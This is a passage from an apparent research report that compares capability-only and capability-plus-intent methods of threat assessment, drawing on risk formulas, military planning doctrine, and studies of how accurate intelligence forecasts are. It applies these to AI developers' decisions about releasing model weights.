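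Cox's other paper, *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, criticizes the formula that SHIRA uses, in which threat is the chance that someone attempts an attack, vulnerability is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the damage it would do. One of his objections is that multiplying average values gives the wrong answer when the factors depend on each other.

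Multiplying the probability of capability by the probability of intent can give the wrong chance that a group has both, because the two may be related. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a group has recruited a chemist. If it has, it is both able and determined to make a chemical weapon, and if it hasn't, it is neither. Capability and intent each have a probability of 0.5, so their product is 0.25, but the chance that the group has both is 0.5. If the chemist would instead talk an otherwise determined group out of making the weapon, the chance of both is zero, but the product is still 0.25. An assessor can get the right answer by multiplying the probability of intent by the probability that a group *with that intent* has the capability.

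SHIRA treats capability and intent as independent, but the same evidence raises both factors. Its capability ratings include a group's efforts to acquire a weapon, and a group that tries to acquire a weapon usually wants to use it.

Cox's other main objection is that attackers react. A defender may estimate an 80% chance of attack on one target and 20% on another, and put guards on the first. If the attackers notice, they'll go for the second, so the defender's response will have made the estimates wrong. NIST uses the term "threat shifting" for when adversaries change some part of their intent in order to get around a defence. Cox prefers to model the attackers' choices directly, with the defender moving first and the attackers then picking the best option left.

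The same could happen to a developer that treats abuse of its own service as evidence of intent. If it tightened its filters and the abusers moved to a downloadable model, it would count less abuse even though their intent hadn't changed.

### Scores as a way to organise an argument

In the same year, French and colleagues published a defence of scoring that doesn't depend on exact arithmetic. They say terrorist attacks are too rare to give statistically meaningful probabilities, so a fully quantitative model would only look precise. SHIRA gives analysts from different agencies defined thresholds, initial rankings and the intelligence behind them, so anyone who disagrees can say where.

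French and colleagues are harsher about leaving out threat, by which they mean capability and intent together. Some methods rank possible attacks only by the target's weaknesses and the damage an attack would do, on the grounds that private organisations can't get threat information from the government. French and colleagues call this "misleading at best and disingenuous at worst", because it exaggerates attacks that nobody is able to carry out. An AI developer that rates capability alone avoids this error but could still exaggerate attacks that nobody wants to carry out.

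Their defence is a good argument for recording capability and intent separately, but it does little to justify multiplying them. If each is rated from 1 to 5, a product of 4 could describe a restrained power (capability 4, intent 1), a middling gang (both 2) or a group of fanatics who can barely do anything (capability 1, intent 4). A model that raises capability matters most in the hands of the fanatics, but the combined score doesn't distinguish them from the other two.

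Ranks also allow some comparisons without multiplication. An actor that ranks at least as high as another on both factors, and higher on at least one, is the greater threat however far apart the levels are. A five-by-five grid has 300 pairs of different boxes, and this rule settles 200 of them. In the other 100, one actor ranks higher on capability and the other on intent, so only evidence about the size of the gaps between levels can settle them. These 100 pairs include most of the comparisons between states and terrorists that make intent worth rating.

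### Groups without clear edges

Vandepeer objects that Singer's formula has no step for identifying a threat before rating it. Analysts developed the model for states, which have known borders, armies and governments. They already knew the Soviet Union existed, so they could start by assessing its capability and intent. With a terrorist group, he argues, they first have to find out that it exists and who belongs to it. He tests this argument on three attacks.

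Before September 11, 2001, American agencies repeatedly warned that al-Qaeda had both the capability and the intention to attack Americans. But they expected an attack overseas, and the FBI thought the group could do little inside the United States and that any members there were under surveillance. Sixteen of the nineteen hijackers had no known link to al-Qaeda, which is apparently why the group chose them. The agencies had rated the organisation high on both capability and intent without knowing who its attackers were.

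Jemaah Islamiyah, the group behind the Bali bombings of October 2002, had concealed its existence. Australian analysts learned of it before the attack but couldn't work out its membership or structure. A month before the bombings, Australia's Defence Intelligence Organisation had pointed to the lack of attacks on Western interests in the region. The agency later said the bombings showed an intent and capability for mass casualties not seen before in South-East Asia, but it gave this rating only after they had killed 202 people, 88 of them Australian.

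The London bombers of 2005 were British citizens who made explosives from easily available materials. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had come across two of them as peripheral figures in another investigation but hadn't identified them because it had more urgent cases to pursue.

These cases show that a high rating for an organisation may be of little help in finding its members. They are weaker evidence about how well the model works overall, because Vandepeer chose three attacks that succeeded. By contrast, the ISC reports that in November 2003 JTAC raised the threat level after credible intelligence of a planned attack, and that the authorities disrupted the plot and arrested those involved.

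Vandepeer's criticism also applies to capability, since nobody can count the money or chemists of a group they haven't found. Capability tiers avoid this problem by describing types of attacker instead of named groups. A developer could describe intent the same way and include a small, poor group that wants mass death, without claiming to know of one.

### No intent and no evidence of intent

On May 26, 2005, JTAC lowered Britain's threat level from "severe" to "substantial". JTAC judged in its summary that no group at the time had "both the current intent AND the capability" for an attack on the country. The July 7 bombings followed six weeks later, and on July 21 a second group tried to set off bombs that failed to detonate. Vandepeer paraphrases JTAC as finding no group with "an intent or capability", which is a stronger claim than JTAC made. JTAC did not rule out groups that had only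 one of the two, and it cautioned that an attack could come without warning.

The ISC concluded that JTAC had reported only that it had no intelligence of a current plot, which didn't mean there was no danger. The committee noted that "substantial" was arguably too high under JTAC's own definitions, since that level required a group with both capability and intent. JTAC had kept it there out of concern about the general amount of extremist activity, and the resulting rating was closer to the real threat than one that followed the definitions would have been. Lowering the level probably made no difference to the attack, because security on public transport followed a separate rating that hadn't changed.

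The ISC recommended that threat levels show the limits of intelligence more formally. Charles Clarke, then Home Secretary, had told the committee that it would be very difficult to build a system that prompts action based on intelligence nobody has. His concern about action was reasonable, but recording that something is unknown is fairly easy, and several scoring methods don't do it.

SHIRA's lowest tier of general interest, for example, covers cases with "no known information or analysis" about a terrorist threat to the sector. A group that analysts have studied and found uninterested gets the same tier as one they have never looked at. Piazza's *Quantifying Threat Actor Assessments*, which rates hackers' capability from 1 to 5, similarly defines its lowest score, "Not Capable", as "No evidence of operational capability".

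Piazza treats intent more carefully by scoring an actor's reasons to attack and separately deducting up to two points for the legal, political and economic ties that might restrain it. Readers can therefore tell a state with no motive from one that has a motive but is holding back.

The IAEA exercise partly separates missing evidence from missing intent, since "not suspected of wanting" and "has stated that it has no desire" are different levels. But it gives the lower rating to the group that denies any interest, and a group planning an attack has good reason to deny it. Neither level shows how thoroughly anyone has investigated the group. A separate column for the strength of the evidence would fix this, and a group that nobody had investigated could then be given the average intent of similar groups. If one in twenty of those groups wants to kill on a large scale, the average intent is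 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is small but can matter a great deal when multiplied by thousands of deaths.

An AI developer would need that column more than JTAC does, because the developer would have to enter "no known information" for the intent of nearly every actor that might download its model. All of these actors would be in the lowest tier of SHIRA's scale for general interest.

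## Why do military planners often set intentions aside?

Like AI developers, military planners often leave intent out. Armies have long taught officers to prepare for what an enemy can do and to be wary of guessing what it wants to do. Major Edwin Schwien's *Combat Intelligence* (1936) gives an early American version of this rule. Schwien had commanded a company in the First World War, graduated from the French war college and then taught at the US Army's staff college at Fort Leavenworth, according to the army historian Mike Bigelow. Schwien told commanders to weigh their mission, their own capabilities, the enemy's capabilities and the terrain. He left out the enemy's intentions because he thought signs of them can mislead.

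*Intelligence Preparation of the Battlefield and Predictive Intelligence* (Thaden, 1986) quotes another warning from Schwien, that a commander who has decided what the enemy probably intends will read all later information as support for that view.

According to Vandepeer, Schwien's example was the German Second Army at the start of the First World War. Bernis, a French colonel who wrote about military intelligence between the wars, describes that army just before the battle of Guise in August 1914. Schwien took most of his examples from French experience, so this is probably the episode he had in mind. The army's commander, Karl von Bülow, was pursuing the retreating French and changed his plan for August 28 repeatedly:

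| Time | Bülow's plan |
|---|---|
| 5:30 pm, August 27 | Stay put and wait for the neighbouring Third Army |
| 8:30 pm | Move the right wing a short way southwest and keep the left wing in place |
| 11 pm | Pull the left wing in towards the centre, ready to force a river crossing |
| 9 am, August 28 | Advance along the whole front |

French radio operators might have intercepted his 5:30 message saying that he would not move, and French airmen might have seen his troops digging trenches the next morning. Both clues would have been genuine, but they would have pointed to a halt on a day when he advanced.

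Bülow then misread the French in the same way. An airman reported only weak rear guards ahead, so Bülow concluded that the French were in full retreat and ordered his army to prepare to besiege the fortress of La Fère. The French attacked on August 29 and surprised him completely.

Bernis recommends listing what the enemy could do and sorting the list into a few broad groups. The groups must cover every enemy move that could affect the commander's plan, and all the moves in one group must affect it in the same way. This doesn't require exact information. For example, if the enemy has at most fifteen large units and ten are busy elsewhere, no more than five can be facing the commander.

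### The most likely and the most dangerous course

In practice, armies have often relied on predictions. Rector, an American major, found that US Army plans are often based on a single predicted enemy course of action, either the most likely or the most dangerous. Choosing the most likely course requires judging what the enemy intends, while choosing the most dangerous requires judging how much damage the enemy could do, whether or not it wants to.

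Thaden objects to planning for the enemy's most likely course of action because that course may still be unlikely. If an enemy has five options with chances of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%, a plan built around the first will be wrong 70% of the time. In December 1944 the Germans surprised the Americans by attacking through the Ardennes, a region of gorges and poor roads. General Eisenhower wrote afterwards that he had been told such an attack was possible but hadn't thought it probable. Thaden allows that Eisenhower's judgement may have been sound on the evidence available.

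Planning for the most dangerous course can also fail. In the summer of 1944, the Germans expected the main Soviet attack to come south of the Pripet Marshes. An attack there seemed the most likely, because three Soviet tank armies were in the area, and the most dangerous, because an advance from there to the Baltic could have trapped two German army groups. The Germans gathered 38 divisions to meet it, taking some from Army Group Center, further north. The Soviets struck Army Group Center first and destroyed about 30 divisions. The Germans had noticed Soviet troops arriving opposite Army Group Center but took them for a supporting force, which is the error Schwien described.

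Thaden advises identifying all the enemy's feasible courses of action, then watching for signs of which one the enemy has begun. This works only if the defender can respond in time.

### Capabilities-based planning

Commanders use Schwien's rule against an enemy they are already fighting, but after the Cold War, American defence planners had to buy forces for wars ten or twenty years away without knowing who the enemy would be. In the 1990s they mostly planned for two wars, a North Korean invasion of South Korea and an Iraqi attack on Kuwait and Saudi Arabia.

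Capabilities-based planning, which was meant to be broader, is defence planning against what an adversary could do, without settling who that adversary is or what it intends. The fullest version is in Davis's 2002 RAND report, *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, which describes it as planning under uncertainty for a wide range of challenges, within a budget that forces planners to choose. The "capabilities" in the name are mainly those American forces would need, whereas Schwien meant the enemy's.

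Davis begins with a list of fifteen possible conflicts, from a Chinese attack on Taiwan to operations against Latin American drug lords. He reduces the list to seven difficult missions that could arise in several of these conflicts. One is to halt an invading army quickly, perhaps within 100 kilometres. An army that meets little resistance on the ground can cover 40 to 100 kilometres a day, so the defenders have a day or two to bring in forces, set up command and communications, get past the enemy's air defences and attack its columns. Planners then test whether a proposed force could do this under varied conditions, such as short warning or attacks on its bases, and compare the options by cost.

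The Pentagon adopted capabilities-based planning in its Quadrennial Defense Review of September 30, 2001. The review said that the United States could not know which country or group would threaten it decades later, but could anticipate the capabilities an adversary might use.

Gaffney (2004), in *Capabilities-Based Planning in the Coming Global Security Environment*, paraphrases Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld as saying that America didn't know whom it would fight but knew how its enemies would fight. Gaffney calls this "nonsense" and points out that Rumsfeld seems not to have anticipated the insurgency in Iraq. The criticism is fair, because how people fight depends partly on who they are and what they want.

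Robert Gates, who replaced Rumsfeld in December 2006, shifted attention back to the enemies that American troops were already fighting. In 2008 he complained of "next-war-itis", the habit of favouring weapons for a future conflict over the needs of current ones. The next year he moved to end production of the F-22 fighter at 187 aircraft. Gaffney had named the F-22 in 2004 as the favourite candidate for cuts to pay for more ground troops. Gates still distrusted predictions, and in 2011 he told cadets at West Point that since Vietnam the country had never correctly predicted its next war.

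### Intentions are hidden

One argument for setting intentions aside is that an enemy can limit knowledge of its plans to a few people, while tanks and ships are hard to hide. According to Thaden, only five people knew the whole Soviet plan for the summer of 1944.

The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because defenders misjudge capabilities too. Before the Soviet invasion of Manchuria in 1945, the Japanese believed that the dry country of eastern Mongolia could support an invading force of no more than 56,000 men, even though they had fought the Soviets in the same area six years earlier. The Soviets put more than 350,000 there. Defenders can also learn part of an attacker's intentions, as the Americans did before the German offensive in the Ardennes. Hitler told the Japanese ambassador in September 1944 that he planned a big offensive in the west after the start of November, and American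 codebreakers passed this to Washington almost at once, though it did not include the location of the attack.

Secrecy is a good reason to distrust a precise forecast of an enemy's plan, but a much weaker reason to discard evidence about the enemy's general aims. How often analysts judge those aims correctly is a separate question.

### Intentions change faster than forces

Intentions can change faster than a country can build up its forces. Bülow could have changed his mind in an evening, far less time than he would have needed to raise another army corps. A defender who needs years to build ships or train troops can't wait to see whether a neighbour turns hostile. Abbot Smith, a historian writing in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (1956), gives examples of changes in intentions that few people would have forecast, including the Yugoslav leader Tito's break with Stalin and America's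 abandonment of isolationism.

The strength of this argument depends on which intentions are meant. Bülow had four plans in under sixteen hours, but he wanted to defeat the French throughout, and the French commander, Charles Lanrezac, had no reason to doubt that. Lanrezac also had a British army on his left that was physically able to attack him, but he didn't prepare for it to attack. Schwien's rule therefore sets aside the enemy's plan after somebody has decided, based on intent, who the enemy is.

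The argument also assumes that capabilities change slowly. Navies do, but a group with the right computers can download a published AI model in an afternoon, and its members' wish to kill, or their lack of one, may well last longer than that. The speed of change is therefore not a general reason for a developer to ignore intent, although the model's weights will still be available years later to people whose aims have changed.

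### Underestimating costs more

The remaining argument is that an army wastes money and effort if it prepares for an attack that never comes, but may be destroyed if it fails to prepare for one that does. Bernis adds that a plan that can beat the largest force the enemy might have will also beat a smaller one, so a commander who overestimates the enemy is still safe.

A defence that would certainly stop an attack is worth buying if it costs less than the damage the attack would do multiplied by the probability of the attack. If the damage would be a hundred times the cost of the defence, a probability of just over 1% is enough. This is a strong argument for taking unlikely attacks seriously. But the probability still matters, and it depends on intent. Smith notes that Britain could certainly have conquered Iceland, which would have affected American security, but American analysts didn't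 bother to consider it because they knew of no British purpose it would serve.

Bernis's point also fails when the defender is short of troops. Preparing to beat the largest possible force on one road may require men from another. In 1944, the Germans south of the Pripet Marshes were well prepared for the attack they expected, which was partly why Army Group Center was so weak.

### A list with no end

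A large country can do far more than anyone could write down or prepare for, so planners have to leave most possibilities out. Smith explains that under the military doctrine of the time, an intelligence officer was supposed to list every important enemy capability, even the improbable ones. Some officers held that the commander must treat every capability on the list as certain to be used. Smith doubted that any competent commander had ever done so.

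National intelligence estimates covered whole countries, so their writers had to leave some capabilities out. Smith gives three grounds for dropping a capability as unlikely to be used: using it would not serve the country's goals, would go against the political, moral or psychological pressures on its leaders, or would bring losses greater than the gains. All three are judgements about intent as this report uses the word, and the third includes deterrence. Smith makes an exception for the gravest dangers. He thought a deliberate Soviet war against the United States highly improbable, but said that no estimate on the Soviet Union would leave it out. *Notes on Intelligence Estimates*, a reply to Smith, similarly says that an estimate should give the relative likelihood of each enemy capability wherever the evidence allows.

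Smith at least states his grounds, whereas Thaden finds that army analysts in the 1980s made similar cuts without telling the commander. Their doctrine called for a chart of expected events for each feasible enemy course of action, but they drew charts only for the courses that seemed most likely. Students at the staff college had to prepare only one chart. Courses without a chart were mostly left out of the plan.

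Davis's list shows a milder form of this. He says a complete list of the capabilities American forces need would be enormous and is unnecessary, because the armed services will provide most of them without being told. His fifteen conflicts include a Russian attack on the Baltic states and an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait, but no attack by Britain. Leaving Britain out is sensible, but it means judgements about intent shaped the list before the analysis began.

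Bernis's groups make the list much shorter without requiring anyone to guess the enemy's plan. But a commander can't use them to work out how much to spend on each group.

### Spreading forces too thin

Suppose a defender has twelve units to guard four roads, and stopping an attack on any road takes five units. If the defender treats all four attacks as equally important, each road gets three units, which is too few to stop an attack. Putting five units on each of two roads would make those two safe, but the defender would then have to judge which attacks are more likely. Holding units back until the attack begins may work better if they can arrive in time.

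Planners may also benefit from a long list of dangers. Gaffney, who has watched Pentagon war scenarios for nearly forty years, says that the military is supposed to lose in them because a loss helps it ask for more money or protect what it has. He complains that the planners invent enemies and give them perfect forces. Real countries have to train people and make new weapons work together, and Gaffney argues that the hostile ones are usually too poor to do this well, while the prosperous ones have better uses for their money. His argument is partly about intent, which a list of the weapons a country could buy would leave out.

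### The security dilemma

Preparing for everything a neighbour could do may also make the neighbour more dangerous. Suppose two countries each have 100 tanks and neither has hostile aims. One judges the other purely by its capability and buys ten more tanks to be safe. The other follows the same rule and wants a 10% lead, so it builds up to 121. The first then needs about 133 to restore its 10% lead. Each country sees the other's growing army as a reason to keep building.

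The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. Singer was concerned with the same problem when he published his threat formula in an article whose title refers to the "armament-tension dilemma". Under his formula, a country that always assumes the other side has maximum intent will see every increase in that side's capability as an equal increase in threat. Its response may raise the other side's real intent, because a frightened government has more reason to strike first.

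This objection is strongest when defensive weapons look the same as offensive ones. It has little force when the other side already wants to attack, because restraint wouldn't reassure Hitler in 1944 or a group bent on mass murder. A planner can't know whether building up will deter the other side or frighten it without some idea of what that side wants.

### A false choice

CSIS's *Bad Idea* (2017), an article from a research centre in Washington, calls the choice between threat-based and capabilities-based planning "a largely false debate". Both kinds of planner assess threats, but they differ in how many they consider. The older, threat-based approach had settled on two wars, and neither happened as planned. The United States invaded Iraq, and by 2017 North Korea still hadn't invaded the South. CSIS concludes that planners should instead debate how to divide money between known dangers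 and those that might appear later. It also thinks people have misunderstood the phrase "capabilities-based planning" too badly for it to be saved.

This is mostly right, since a planner can use capability to draw up a wide list of threats and then use intent, with its uncertainty stated, to decide how much weight each one deserves. But CSIS is writing about planners who use both methods. A scale that ranks attackers by resources and never considers their motives completes only the first step, so there is still a real choice between that scale and one that includes intent.

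### From commanders to developers

An AI developer can borrow part of the military rule by listing what a model could help someone do without first deciding who would want to do it. This is a good way to find dangers that nobody has thought of. Bernis's method of grouping would also help, because a developer could put together all the misuses that would lead to the same decision, such as withholding the weights, without having to predict which of them somebody will attempt.

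Smith also distinguishes gross capability, meaning what a country could do if nobody opposed it, from net capability, which accounts for opposition. A test of whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen measures something close to gross capability. Any resulting harm also depends on police, vaccines and the companies that screen orders for dangerous DNA.

But a commander decides how to defend against an enemy that already has its forces, while a developer decides whether to supply the capability at all. To prepare for the worst, the commander commits troops and money, whereas the developer has to refuse the model to everyone, including the many people who would put it to good use. C in the formula above then becomes the value those people lose. That value may be large, which raises the chance of disaster needed to justify withholding the weights, but even a small chance is enough if the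 possible disaster is big enough.

The commander also starts with a known enemy. Nearly everyone who downloads a model has no plan to attack, and the developer doesn't know who the exceptions are. If the developer followed the military rule and assumed that every capable user would attack, it could hardly publish anything useful. Assuming that only some would attack is already an estimate of intent, and the developer would do better to write it down where others can challenge it.

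Thaden's advice to watch for the enemy's first moves can work when access to a model is closed, but a developer who releases open weights has to assess the threat beforehand.

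## How do analysts estimate intent, and how often are they right?

A developer that includes intent in its risk assessment will mostly rely on other people's judgements, especially those of intelligence services. These services have been estimating intent for about a century, but few have checked how often they are right. The best measurements come from Canada, and most of the other evidence comes from histories of wars and inquiries into disasters.

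### The evidence and how it misleads

*Surprise Attack* (1988), by Ephraim Kam, a former senior analyst in Israel's defence ministry, is the standard book on how such estimates fail. It draws on eleven attacks between 1940 and 1973. Chorev (1996), an Israeli colonel, uses the work of Kam and other scholars of surprise in a study of the 1973 Middle East war, also called *Surprise Attack*. Chorev says that victims usually have plenty of signs that an attack is coming but misread them.

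Statements are the easiest evidence of intent to get. But leaders can easily make threats they don't mean, so a bluff can sound just like a real threat. Before the 1973 war, Israel paid little attention to threats from Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, because it thought his army couldn't carry them out.

A stolen or intercepted plan is weaker evidence of intent than it seems, because it shows only that somebody has worked out how to attack. Armies draw up many plans they never use. The leader may not have decided yet, which leaves no decision for a spy to discover. Chorev notes that intentions are especially hard to track when a single ruler can change course at the last minute.

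A human source close to a leader can sometimes report a decision, but the source may be lying. Before the American invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball lied when he said Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories.

Past behaviour helps analysts estimate intent as long as the actor and its circumstances stay much the same. It helps least with an actor's first attack of a given kind, which matters most but has no precedent in the actor's record.

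Preparations are harder to fake, since moving an army costs money, but the same movements can come before an attack, an exercise or a defence against a feared attack. NIPP (2025), an American defence think tank, recounts that Israeli intelligence explained the enemy's movements in 1973 as an exercise. The evidence doesn't always get better as an attack gets closer, though Cynthia Grabo writes in *Strategic Warning* that the belief that it does is widely held. The last days can bring fewer new signs than the weeks before, because an army already in position has little left to do, and analysts may mistake the quiet for a reduced threat.

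Finally, analysts can infer an actor's intent from the size and type of its forces. Intelligence services have relied heavily on this method.

### Summit meetings and missile counts

For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to find out what people looked at when judging an adversary's long-term intentions. She compared political leaders with their own intelligence services in three cases: Britain facing Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and the United States facing the Soviet Union under President Carter and in President Reagan's second term. She sorted their judgements by whether they saw the adversary as expansionist, satisfied with things as they were, or "opportunistic", meaning that it wanted more but wouldn't sacrifice much to get it.

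The leaders relied heavily on personal impressions. Neville Chamberlain met Hitler three times in September 1938 and came away believing he could trust Hitler's word. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had concluded by mid-1934, partly from Hitler's writings and speeches, that Hitler meant to change the borders of eastern Europe. Chamberlain changed his mind only in March 1939, when German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in breach of the assurances Hitler had given him.

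Carter's advisers drew different conclusions about Soviet intent from the same actions. After the Soviet Union intervened in Ethiopia in 1978, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, thought the intervention was part of a larger plan, while Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought the Soviets were taking advantage of an opportunity. Vance still saw them as opportunistic after they invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Carter, who had met the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev that June and thought they had an understanding, took the invasion partly as a personal betrayal and decided that the Soviets were expansionist.

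Reagan, by contrast, came to see Soviet intentions as less hostile after four summits with Mikhail Gorbachev. He had other evidence, including the start of the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan, but he said repeatedly that he changed his mind partly because he liked Gorbachev. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary until 1987, knew of the Soviet concessions and never changed his view.

The American intelligence agencies mostly inferred Soviet intentions from Soviet weapons. Under Carter, they argued in their joint estimates that Soviet foreign policy would get more aggressive as the military balance moved in Moscow's favour. They disagreed about how hostile the Soviets were, but the agencies that thought Soviet forces were stronger also thought Soviet aims were more aggressive. Under Reagan, they overestimated Soviet strategic forces, which Yarhi-Milo considers an important reason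 why they overstated Soviet hostility. In the available estimates, they did not revise their view of Soviet aims until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan and his secretary of state had changed theirs.

Britain's military chiefs reasoned similarly. In April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, but it invaded Poland in September 1939. Yarhi-Milo acknowledges that this case is weaker evidence about intelligence services, because political intelligence was the Foreign Office's job.

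Yarhi-Milo did not set out to test whose estimates were right, and her cases don't favour either personal impressions or weapons counts. Personal impressions misled Chamberlain badly but seem to have served Reagan fairly well. Counting weapons made the Americans slow to notice that Gorbachev was different from earlier Soviet leaders, though it had at least alerted the British to Germany's growing strength.

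### One piece of evidence, two ratings

Yarhi-Milo's findings are a problem for anyone who uses a capability–intent matrix, because the two ratings may come from the same evidence. If an analyst rates an adversary's capability by counting its missiles, and then rates its intent as high because it has so many, the intent rating adds no new information, even though it appears to.

Inferring intent from capability also magnifies errors. If an analyst sets intent proportional to capability (I = kC), Singer's formula for threat, T = C × I, becomes T = kC². An analyst who overestimates capability by 20% then overestimates the threat by 44%, since 1.2² = 1.44.

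Yarhi-Milo finds that the American estimates were also circular. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to project future Soviet forces, then used those projections to infer Soviet intentions.

Cox objected that capability and intent can be related in the world. Here the analyst relates them by inferring intent from capability, and a better rule for multiplying the ratings won't fix that. Some inference is reasonable, because an actor that expects to win has more reason to attack, and a government's heavy spending on weapons it doesn't need for defence is some evidence of its intent. But an assessor can at least require each intent rating to cite evidence other than the actor's resources, and mark the rating as unsupported if there is none.

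The same error can also lead analysts to underestimate intent. Chorev says that an analyst who thinks an enemy can't attack successfully will tend not to take its intentions seriously. An AI developer could easily make this mistake with a small, poor group by rating its capability as low, finding no sign of expensive preparations, and concluding that the group wasn't serious. If the developer's model then raised the group's capability, both ratings would be wrong.

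### 1,514 Canadian forecasts

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored forecasts by fifteen analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit between March 2005 and December 2011. In the internal versions of their reports, the analysts gave each forecast a probability from 0/10 to 10/10. Two experts from outside the unit later judged whether each event had happened. As a check, both experts coded the same fifty forecasts, and they agreed on 90% of them.

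The researchers started with 3,881 judgements and dropped explanations of past events, conditional forecasts ("if this happens, then that is likely"), forecasts without a number and forecasts with an unclear outcome. After a few smaller exclusions, they had 1,514 forecasts left.

They measured discrimination, which is how well the analysts separated events that happened from events that didn't, and calibration, which is how closely the analysts' probabilities matched how often the events happened. If the analysts were well calibrated, about 75% of the events they gave a 75% chance would happen.

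The analysts were very good at distinguishing events that would happen from events that wouldn't. If any probability above 50% counts as a prediction that the event would happen, they were right 94% of the time. The variance in the outcomes was 0.24, which implies that either 40% or 60% of the events happened, so always predicting the more common outcome would have been right only about 60% of the time. The analysts also scored 0.940 on a standard measure of this ability, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This means that if you picked at random one event that happened and one that didn't, the analysts would have given the higher probability to the one that happened about 94% of the time.

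The researchers also used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with an event that happens counted as 1 and one that doesn't as 0:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score most. The Canadian analysts scored 0.074, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

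The analysts' calibration was good, though their stated probabilities typically differed from the actual frequencies by about 13 percentage points. Their main error was underconfidence. Mandel and Barnes reduced the gap to under 5 points by making the forecasts more extreme, for example by treating 75% as 90% and 25% as 10%.

The results held up when the researchers added back the excluded forecasts under pessimistic assumptions. For instance, treating every forecast without a number as a 50% guess raised the Brier score only to 0.097. Senior analysts did somewhat better than junior ones. Harder questions lowered the discrimination score from 0.966 to 0.913, which is still high.

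Mandel and Barnes followed this up in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), which drew on 3,622 forecasts. They could score 2,013 of these, all expressed in words such as "likely", by translating the words into numbers. The analysts were again very accurate but underconfident. Mandel and Barnes found no evidence that the analysts did well mainly because they had picked easy topics. For example, forecasts singled out as key judgements were as accurate as the rest.

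The best political experts in a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 76% for the Canadians. The two studies used different questions and conditions. A co-author of the Canadian study warns in the magazine Policy Options against both declaring victory for intelligence analysts and explaining the result away. We also can't assume that other services do as well. Mandel and Irwin (2021), who review about a decade of this research in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, say that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy and so don't know it.

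### Nobody has a score for intent alone

The Canadian figures cover forecasts of every kind. Some were about intent, such as one that gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Others must have been about elections, economies or the strength of rival factions. Mandel and Barnes compared forecasts by difficulty, importance, time frame and the analyst's seniority. They did not separate out forecasts about intent, so the 94% is not a success rate for judging intent.

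The study is even harder to apply to AI misuse because the researchers set aside conditional forecasts, which made up 15% of the original judgements. A developer needs this kind of forecast, because it wants to know whether a group would use a biological weapon if a model helped it make one.

The other is the scale, on which the lowest forecast an analyst could give above zero was 10%. The researchers' correction for underconfidence turned a 10% forecast into 0%, which improved the average score and may be sensible for elections. It would be reckless for an attack that could kill a million people, because the difference between a probability of zero and one in a thousand is a thousand expected deaths.

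### Five well-known estimates

| Case | What analysts estimated | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cuba, September 1962 (United States) | The Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles there | The first missiles had already arrived |
| Egypt and Syria, 1973 (Israel) | They would not be in a position to go to war until about 1975 | They attacked on October 6, 1973 |
| Iraq, October 2002 (United States) | It had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme | Investigators found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme after the invasion |
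| Russia, early 2022 (United States) | It would invade Ukraine and might take Kyiv within days | It invaded on February 24 and failed to take Kyiv |
| Hamas, before October 2023 (Israel) | It did not want a major war and could manage only limited raids | It sent thousands of fighters into Israel and killed about 1,200 people |

The Cuban estimate was based on past Soviet behaviour and a judgement of the risks. Analysts reasoned that placing missiles in Cuba would be a bigger risk than any the Soviet Union had taken before. Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote the estimate, later argued that the real mistake was the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's, since he had to remove the missiles. Kent had a point about Khrushchev, but an estimate of intent has to allow for leaders who misjudge their own interests. The CIA's director, John McCone, had guessed correctly by asking what the new anti-aircraft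 missiles in Cuba were meant to protect.

Israel misjudged Arab intent in 1973 because of how it estimated Arab capability. On September 17 the head of military intelligence told the general staff that the Arab states couldn't go to war for the moment because Israel controlled the air. Israel did not know that Egypt had given up on acquiring long-range aircraft and would shield its troops with anti-aircraft missiles instead. Israel also assumed that nobody starts a war without expecting to win it. Chorev explains that Sadat wanted a limited war to break the political deadlock, and that it could do so even if his army lost.

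The mistake was damaging because Israel depended on reservists and its plans assumed more than 48 hours' warning. On October 5 the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, put the regular forces on their highest alert but did not approve calling up the reserves. American analysts did no better. In a review quoted in Batchelder's *Combating Surprise*, the American agencies called their own analysis "quite simply, obviously, and starkly—wrong."

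In Iraq, analysts were mainly wrong about capability, partly because of what they believed about intent. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had obstructed inspectors for years, so analysts wrongly took his secrecy as a sign that he was hiding weapons. They were roughly right about his intent, since the American-led survey team reported in 2004 that he did want to restart weapons programmes once sanctions ended.

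The Ukrainian case separates intent from capability most clearly. American and British agencies warned publicly for weeks that Russia would invade, but they overrated the Russian army. The head of America's Defense Intelligence Agency told senators in March 2022 that he had been wrong to doubt Ukraine's will to fight. French intelligence made the opposite mistake, correctly expecting an invasion to be very costly but misjudging Vladimir Putin's intent. France's top general, Thierry Burkhard, said afterwards that his services had thought the cost would lead Russia to choose another option.

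Israeli military inquiries into the Hamas attack, published in February 2025, found that intelligence officers had for years believed Hamas feared a full-scale war and preferred to govern Gaza in relative quiet. The officers thought Hamas could cross the border at eight points at most, but it had more than sixty routes. Israel had obtained a Hamas plan for a mass assault well over a year before the attack, and analysts had treated it as an aspiration beyond the group's means.

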